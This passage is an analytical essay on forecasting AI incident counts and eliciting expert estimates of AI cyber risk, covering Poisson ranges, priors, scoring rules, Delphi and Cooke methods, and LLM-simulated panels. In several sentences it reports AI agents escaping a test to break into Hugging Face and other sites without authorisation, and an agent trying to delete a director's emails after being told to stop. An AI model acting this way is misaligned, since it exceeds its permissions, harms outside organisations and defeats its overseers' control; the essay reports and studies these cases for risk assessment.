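The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

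### Forecasting the 2025 count

The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(N=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!},$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A no-change forecast for 2025 sets $\lambda$ to the 233 incidents of 2024. The standard deviation is then about 15, and 95% of outcomes should fall between 203 and 263. Because 233 is itself only one noisy year, a more careful range is 191 to 275. The actual count of 362 was far above both.

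A growth forecast did much better. RockCyber, a cybersecurity blog, reports that the 2024 count was 56.4% higher than the 2023 count, which implies a 2023 count of about 149. Another year of the same growth gives 364 for 2025, two more than the actual count.

That accuracy was partly luck, because the editors keep adding incidents to past years. Quarterly figures from Surfshark, a privacy software company, add up to 123 incidents for 2023 (54, 33, 14 and 22). The 2023 count had grown to about 149 by the time the 2024 count appeared. The 2024 count also grew, from 233 to 265 by July 2025, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025).

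| Count for 2023 | Count for 2024 | Growth | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 (revised) | 233 (early) | 56% | 364 |
| 123 (early) | 233 (early) | 89% | 441 |
| 149 (revised) | 265 (revised) | 78% | 471 |

The forecast of 364 is based on a revised count for one year and an unrevised count for the other, which makes growth look slower than it was. Using early counts for both years gives a forecast of 441, which is 22% above the early count of 362 for 2025. The no-change forecast was 36% too low. The average of the 441 and no-change forecasts is 337, which is 7% too low, because one forecast was too high and the other too low. A single year is little evidence that averaging would work again.

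Forecasters can also project a total partway through the year. In June 2023, Surfshark (2023) projected that year's total from the average number of incidents per month so far. The same rule applied to the first two quarters gives 174, well above the early count of 123. Surfshark suggested that the drop in late 2023 might show companies starting to prevent incidents, but delays in adding cases probably explain part of it. The rule did better in 2025, when doubling the 163 incidents recorded by the start of July gives 326 for the year, 10% below the early count.

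These results compare simple rules with each other, not with experts. A fair test would be to have a panel of experts predict the 2026 incident count as first reported in the next AI Index. The no-change forecast for that count is 362, and repeating the 55% growth between the last two first-reported counts gives 562.

### Why the Poisson range is too narrow

The AI Incident Database's quarterly additions show how a steady rate can suddenly change. Atherton (2025) listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025, and the next two roundups listed 108 and 109. These counts vary even less than a Poisson distribution would predict. Their average is 106, and the 95% range for the next quarter, allowing for uncertainty in the average, is 83 to 129. The actual count was 148. The database then added another 210 incidents in the three and a half months to mid-November 2026.

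Part of the rise to 148 came from the editor's own research. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through local news, and 15 of the new incidents were from Kosovo, including some from the year before. Without the Kosovo cases, the quarter's total would have been 133, still just above the range.

Incidents that arrive in groups break the assumption of independence. If they always came in groups of four, the standard deviation would be twice the Poisson figure and the range would be 59 to 153, which includes 148. A forecaster can estimate this extra spread by comparing the variance of past counts with their average, but needs more than three quarters of data.

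### The count and the risk per use

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities,

$$N=U\times r\times d,$$

where $U$ is the amount of AI use, $r$ the number of incidents per use and $d$ the share of incidents that reach the record. The count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If use grew by 40% and the share recorded by 11%, that would explain the whole rise with no change in the risk per use. These two percentages are invented, but nothing in the count itself rules them out.

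Press attention affects $d$. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) says that incidents are probably undercounted, especially where there is less media coverage. Attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of coverage had grown while others' had shrunk.

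Heavy coverage can cause one event to be counted as several. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, appears in July as OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). It appears again a month later, with other cases, in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists the break-in as one incident with 12 reports.

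New legal duties to report incidents also change $d$. If a law raised the share of incidents that companies report from 10% to 60%, the official count would be six times as high with no change in safety. A forecaster who fitted a trend across the start of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would mistake the increase in reporting for an increase in danger. The safest approach is to start a new series when each law takes effect.

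To learn whether AI is becoming safer to use, a forecaster needs to divide incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of conversations, miles driven or tasks given to agents. In aviation, for example, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. The OECD instead divides AI incidents by all AI news. That ratio has fallen, but the amount of news also depends on product launches and share prices.

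Total harm depends on both the risk per use and the amount of use. If the risk per use halves while use triples, total harm rises by half, and an emergency service has to plan for the total. Forecasting the two separately still helps, because use may follow a steady trend even when the number of recorded incidents does not.

### When the count is zero

The usual alternative to a forecast of zero is the rule of succession, which Grilo used for Metaculus questions. It starts by treating every probability $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ events in $n$ cases, the updated probability of an event in the next case is

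$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{k+1}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With no events, this is $1/(n+2)$.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly chance of an event, not a best estimate. If that chance is $p$, the chance of no events in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$. If $p$ were higher, the chance of at least one event in those years would be more than 95%. The approximation is poor when $n$ is small, so the table uses the exact limit.

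| Years without an AI catastrophe | Next year | Next ten years | Upper limit for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (since AI research began) | 1/72, or 1.4% | 12% | 4.2% |
| 4 (since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out) | 1/6, or 17% | 67% | 53% |

The two forecasts for next year differ by a factor of 12 only because they start counting from different dates. Neither date is clearly right. AI programs of the 1960s could not have caused a catastrophe, so their safe record is almost no evidence about today's systems. The last four years are more relevant, but with so few years the forecast depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption. That assumption implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, which few people would have accepted for 1956 or for 2023.

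Counting years also ignores the growth in use. Suppose people have used AI agents $U$ times without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about $3/U$ on the risk per use. If use doubles every year, next year will bring about as many uses as all previous years together, so the bound allows up to about three expected catastrophes in that year. A clean record is therefore weak reassurance when use is growing quickly.

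Human extinction has never happened, but this is much weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for an event that leaves survivors, because anyone able to make the forecast would find the same record however high the risk was.

### Semi-informative priors

Semi-informative priors are an attempt to choose a more reasonable starting assumption. Tom Davidson developed them at Open Philanthropy in 2021 to estimate when AI might reach human level. He based them on a little general evidence, such as how often researchers achieve similarly ambitious goals, and deliberately left out detailed evidence about recent progress.

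In the simplest version, the forecaster first chooses a probability for the first year, $1/m$. After $n$ years without the event, the probability for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{m+n}.$$

The rule of succession is the special case where $m$ is 2. With a more plausible first-year probability, the starting date matters much less.

| Probability for the first year | After 70 quiet years | After 4 quiet years |
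|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (rule of succession) | 1.4% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.96% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.093% | 0.100% |

With a first-year probability of 1/100, the estimates from the two starting dates differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 12. However, choosing between 1/100 and 1/1,000 changes the estimate by a factor of six to ten. The main disagreement is therefore about the first-year probability instead of the starting date, and forecasters can at least argue about that probability from comparable cases. They can look at other research goals when forecasting a technology, and for an AI catastrophe they might look at how often new technologies have caused disasters of that size, which again requires a reference class.

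A forecaster can also count cases by research effort or computing power instead of years, which gives recent years more weight. This seems sensible for AI, but it raises the forecast when effort is growing fast. A forecaster who has no strong reason to prefer one version should report the range, because a single figure such as 1.4% or 17% looks like a measurement but depends mostly on which version the forecaster chose.

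### Sempere's objection

Comparing forecasters' scores may not settle such disagreements. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere points out that "predict no change" can do well for a long time and then fail. For example, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the wait for one is 50 years on average. Until it happens, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than those who correctly say 2%.

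The Brier scores show how small the differences are.

| | Always 2% | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Each quiet year | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Year of the catastrophe | 0.9604 | 1 |
| Expected total over 50 years | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The 0% forecast scores better by 0.0004 in each year without a catastrophe. In the year of a catastrophe, the 2% forecast scores better by 0.0396, which offsets 99 years of those small losses. Sempere's point therefore holds until the catastrophe happens. Once the scores include it, the correct forecaster is usually ahead, but by then the forecast can no longer help prevent it.

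After ten years, there is an 82% chance that no catastrophe has happened and the 0% forecast is ahead. After 50 years, the chance is still 36%. It is hard to tell the two forecasts apart using results that cover only about three years, like those of the XPT so far, unless the results include many independent risks.

A logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence more heavily. If the true annual probability is 2%, the expected total penalty over 50 years is 4.9 for a forecaster who gives 2% every year and 7.0 for one who gives 0.1%. But the lower forecast still scores better in every year without an event, so the logarithmic score does not remove the need to wait for one.

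Small errors in probability can change a decision while barely affecting the Brier score, which is a strong reason not to set a baseline's weight by its past score on catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose a pooled forecast correctly puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and the organiser then gives a quarter of the weight to a no-change forecast of 0% because it has scored well. The pooled forecast falls to 1.5%, and the expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.000025 a year. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected yearly loss appears to fall from $20 million to $15 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $17 million a year would then wrongly look too expensive.

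Prevention makes forecasts even harder to score. If people act on a high forecast and no catastrophe follows, the forecast will look wrong even if their actions prevented one. Sempere notes that forecasters could instead estimate the risk if nobody acted, but then there would be no way to score the estimate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Past incident counts include almost no events like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. During a test, AI agents from OpenAI got into the platform's systems, reached internal data and credentials, and carried out thousands of actions, though nobody had authorised them to attack a real company.

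At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have asked whether AI agents would break out of a test and attack an outside organisation in 2026. They did, so the no-change forecast of 0% got a Brier score of 1, where lower is better. The rule of succession gave 1.4% when based on 70 years without such an event and 20% when based on only the three years since the start of 2023. Those forecasts scored 0.97 and 0.64. All three did worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25, but one surprising event can't show that the probabilities were wrong.

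A broader reference class would have included earlier cases. One batch of incidents listed by Atherton includes a Chinese state-linked group's use of Claude Code for largely autonomous spying in 2025, although people chose the targets. In February 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta director who had told it to stop. The database did not add that case until its May to July batch, so a forecaster counting cases in April would have missed it.

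Evidence about AI systems' abilities was probably more useful than any count of past events. By the end of 2025 the best systems could complete 82% of the Cybench hacking tasks, up from 35% or 45% a year earlier. That made a serious break-in more feasible, though it did not show that agents would attempt one. An expert who knew the test scores and how companies isolated their tests could reasonably have forecast a probability well above the one given by the rule of succession, and averaging that forecast with a forecast of zero would have made it worse.

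If the number of cases stays the same, one event doubles the rule's estimate. Counting 2026 as a year with an event makes the forecast for 2027 2/6, or 33%, on the short reference class and 2/73, or 2.7%, on the long one. Both forecasts now look too low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reported that several cases of AI models acting against real systems without permission had surfaced within a few weeks. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian health department website in June, the month before the Hugging Face break-in. In late October, agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit Epoch AI's website.

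Several events happened in half a year, so a forecast of the count per month or per thousand agent tests is now more useful than a yes-or-no forecast for the year. But companies, journalists and governments have been looking harder since July, so some of the apparent rise may come from better detection. A no-change forecast based on California's official count could also start from zero again, because SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

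## Structured expert elicitation in AI risk models

When a harm has no recorded cases, a risk assessor can't fit a trend line and has little basis for a base rate. The usual alternative is structured expert elicitation, which other fields have used for decades. Lorenz and Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants.

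### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The organiser sends every expert the same briefing. Each works alone and returns estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to sway the rest. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

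IDEA is a shorter variant that adds a conversation. Its name gives the steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and reasons and talk them through with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates with a formula, often a plain mean.

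The discussion lets experts share evidence and discover that they have read a question differently. They don't have to agree, and participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity still disagreed after months of argument. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the IDEA protocol, reports that the protocol performed well against prediction markets in early research.

For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The organiser can then stretch the ranges to a common level of confidence. For example, if an expert's best guess is 30 and they are 60% sure of a range from 20 to 40, stretching it to 80% gives a range of about 17 to 43.

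### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts test the experts before combining their answers. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer "seed" questions whose answers only the analysts know. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used the method to forecast price changes.

In the standard version, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write $p_i$ for those shares and $s_i$ for the shares of an expert's $N$ seed questions whose answers fell in each bin. The calibration score is

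$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. If $r_i$ is the share of a common scale that bin $i$ covers, the score on one question is

$$I=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

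and the organiser averages it over the questions. An expert whose 90% range covers about a quarter of the scale scores roughly 1. Each expert's weight is proportional to $C\times I$, and an expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
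|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36% |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Expert 3 gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten correct answers fell outside them, when only about one should have. If the experts' mean forecasts of next year's attacks are 100, 200 and 600, the combined forecast is 300 with equal weights and 136 with Cooke's weights.

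### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and Goossens used 45 past studies to compare Cooke's weights with equal weights and with the single best expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the studies, and higher than both equal weights and the best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens scored the methods with the same formula and seed questions that had set Cooke's weights, so those weights would be expected to score higher.

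Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, responded by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good.

However, the advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. The test multiplied the two scores, so the performance-weighted forecasts scored about 1.5 times as high overall (0.75 × 2). A safety team might reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated ranges, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcomes the team most needs to prepare for.

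*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises a separate objection from Bolger and Rowe. They argued that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Because $C$ is the probability of doing this badly by luck, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. One of two perfectly calibrated experts will therefore get more than twice the other's score about half the time. The gap between Experts 1 and 2 above is almost no evidence that Expert 1 is better calibrated, but Expert 3's score is strong evidence of overconfidence. Scores are even less reliable when the seed questions are related, because an expert could get ten questions about AI benchmarks in the same year wrong for the same reason.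 *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

Cooke's model thus seems better at removing bad experts than at ranking good ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar result with AI models in place of human experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights helped most when the pool included unreliable models.

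### From hacking tests to real attacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to connect benchmark scores with harm. In the pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated how likely a criminal group with an AI model of a given ability would be to successfully develop and deploy malware at a large company. The study defined ability by the hardest Cybench hacking task the model could solve. Experts considered five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.

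The team invited twenty people, and seven gave estimates at a two-hour online workshop. The team later excluded two of the seven for misreading the question. The experts worked in two groups with the same materials and had 15 minutes for each task. The table gives the mean final estimates of the five people who answered every question.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task AI can solve | Group A (3 people) | Group B (2 people) |
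|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A thought many criminal groups had limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the hardest tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought real malware development was much messier than isolated puzzles. Discussion within each group did not bring the two groups closer, and on the second-hardest task the gap between them grew from 18 points to 25. But discussion did clear up some confusion. For example, one person's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%.

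SaferAI's larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model simulated five different experts to produce the estimates, and one human expert reviewed the results.

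The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. On the ransomware scenario, the AI-simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, total risk would be 97% lower if all three quantities were 70% lower. The actual human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

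Neither SaferAI study used known-answer questions to weight its experts. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes simple calibration exercises, but only as training. The ransomware study weighted all experts equally. Murray and colleagues advise against using that study's exact numbers for decisions.

### Larger panels and simulated ones

In a much larger Delphi study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The panel thought 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations continued their existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Its 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so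 it doesn't show how much individual experts disagreed.

These answers are hard to combine into an overall risk because the categories overlap, and one event could belong to several. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The definition of catastrophe was also broad, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

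Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with AI models, which they gave different expert personas and ran through Delphi rounds. To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. They used the mean of those other results as a simple baseline for comparison.

| Benchmark | Baseline's average error | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
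|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 points | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 points | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 points | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The GPT-5.1 panel's error was 54% to 78% lower than the baseline's. Elicitation methods for AI risk are rarely compared with a baseline on questions with known answers, as this one was. However, the baseline was weak because it treated new and old agents alike. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the panels' skill disappeared. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

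Lorenz and Fritz also reran SaferAI's pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by almost 17. Agreement with Group A is only weak evidence that the panel was accurate, though, because Group B may have been right.

### Whether anyone can check the estimates

None of these studies has yet scored its risk estimates against real attacks or catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without observing the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

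Parts of a model are easier to test than the whole. For example, trials can measure how much AI helps novices, and SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such trials begin. One of its models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a change large enough for security firms to notice.

A rise in attacks would still be hard to attribute to AI, because defences and criminal tactics change too. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, there will also be fewer non-AI attacks for comparison. Jackson and colleagues add that sources often disagree about how much damage past attacks caused.

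### What each method can supply

Surveys, forecasting platforms, trend lines and structured elicitation answer different questions.

| Method | What it supplies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | The views of a whole profession | Many replies from a representative sample |
| Open forecasting platform | Frequently updated forecasts with a track record | Questions that will resolve |
| Trend line | A forecast that anyone can recalculate | A measured series |
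| Structured elicitation | Estimates of unmeasured or hypothetical quantities, with reasons | Scarce experts and weeks of their time |

A trend line can forecast when AI will be able to solve the hardest task, but it can't replace SaferAI's experts in estimating what would follow. There is no series of malware success rates for criminals using AI models of different abilities.

In the pilot, the second part mattered far more. The five experts' mean estimate was 48% if AI could solve the second-hardest task and 58% if it could solve the hardest. Even a perfect forecast of which task AI will reach would move the estimate by only 10 points, whereas the two groups differed by 34 points on what solving the hardest task would mean. Further research on how well puzzle-solving carries over to real attacks would help more than a better trend line.

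### Showing the experts a baseline first

The simplest way to include a baseline is to put it in the briefing. In the pilot, the briefing for all participants included professional forecasters' estimate that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The final estimates for the easiest task were all between 25.5% and 30%. Participants may have anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they had just seen, or they may equally have made a sensible judgment that an AI model with such modest skills would hardly help. The pilot had no comparison group that didn't see the figure, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

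*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small test of whether experts accept false numbers. The researchers asked one cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of these, along with the reasoning behind them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one person, who was looking for mistakes and might have missed a smaller distortion.

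Experts can also ignore a baseline or misread it. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, even though AI was supposed to increase the quantity. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the AI panelists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question asked for the size of a payment once a victim pays. Stating that condition explicitly brought the GPT-5.1 panel within 6% of the human median. Organisers should therefore say exactly what a baseline measures.

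A proper test of whether the baseline changes experts' estimates would show it to a random half of the panel, but a small panel can detect only large effects. The five experts' estimates for the hardest task had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With five people in each half, the baseline would have to shift the average by about 27 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With a panel of 272, a shift of 4 or 5 points would be enough.

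### Scoring a baseline like an expert

In Cooke's model, a baseline could be scored on the seed questions and weighted like an expert, so the organiser wouldn't have to decide in advance how much to trust it. The baseline would need a range as well as a central value, and the range can be based on past changes. Suppose a no-change forecast is added to the three experts above, and all ten true answers fall inside its wide ranges, five above the median and five below. Its calibration score is then 0.55. If its information score is 0.4 and the experts' scores stay the same, it gets about 14% of the total weight.

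A baseline can be used only on seed questions that have a series of past data, which the real questions often lack. A trend line could be given a large weight for predicting benchmark scores, yet provide no estimate of the damage from a new kind of attack. Experts face a milder version of this problem, since their skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the real ones.

### Giving a baseline a fixed share

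Giving a baseline forecast a fixed share of the final pool avoids the need for seed questions, but in a risk model the result depends on whether the organiser applies that share to each factor or to the total. Suppose the experts think AI will double each of the four factors in an attack model, which raises total risk 16-fold. Giving a no-change forecast a quarter of the weight lowers the increase to 9.4-fold if done for each factor, and to 12.25-fold if done only for the total.

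In these models, "no change" means that AI gives attackers no extra help. The experts disagree about whether that is true, so including a no-change forecast favors one side. In the pilot, giving it a quarter of the weight would have lowered the estimate for the hardest task from 58% to 50% without any new evidence. There is no record of outcomes to show whether that weight is too high or too low.

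### Using a baseline only as a check

For harms that nobody has measured, I think the case for keeping baselines out of the pool is stronger. A blended number double-counts figures that the experts have already seen and hides disagreements that a decision-maker should know about. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that differences between the results of several risk models used side by side show which assumptions matter most.

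An organiser can check estimates against a baseline and ask for an explanation whenever one looks odd. This check would have flagged the expert whose estimate was three times too low to make sense. It would also have flagged the AI-simulated experts' estimates, which implied that current AI reduces the expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts did write that AI tools might hinder attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction came from the simulated experts replacing the baseline's wide, skewed ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average.

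A baseline is a weak check on expert estimates when it is vague. The rule of succession gives a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe over the five years that Saeri and colleagues asked about if the record starts in 1956, and 56% if it starts with ChatGPT. Almost any answer would fall in that range, including the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

Because IDEA has two rounds, the organiser can use the baseline as a check without anchoring the first estimates. They can collect the first estimates privately, introduce the baseline during the discussion and then ask for the second estimates. Anyone who suspects that the baseline had too much influence can go back to the first set.
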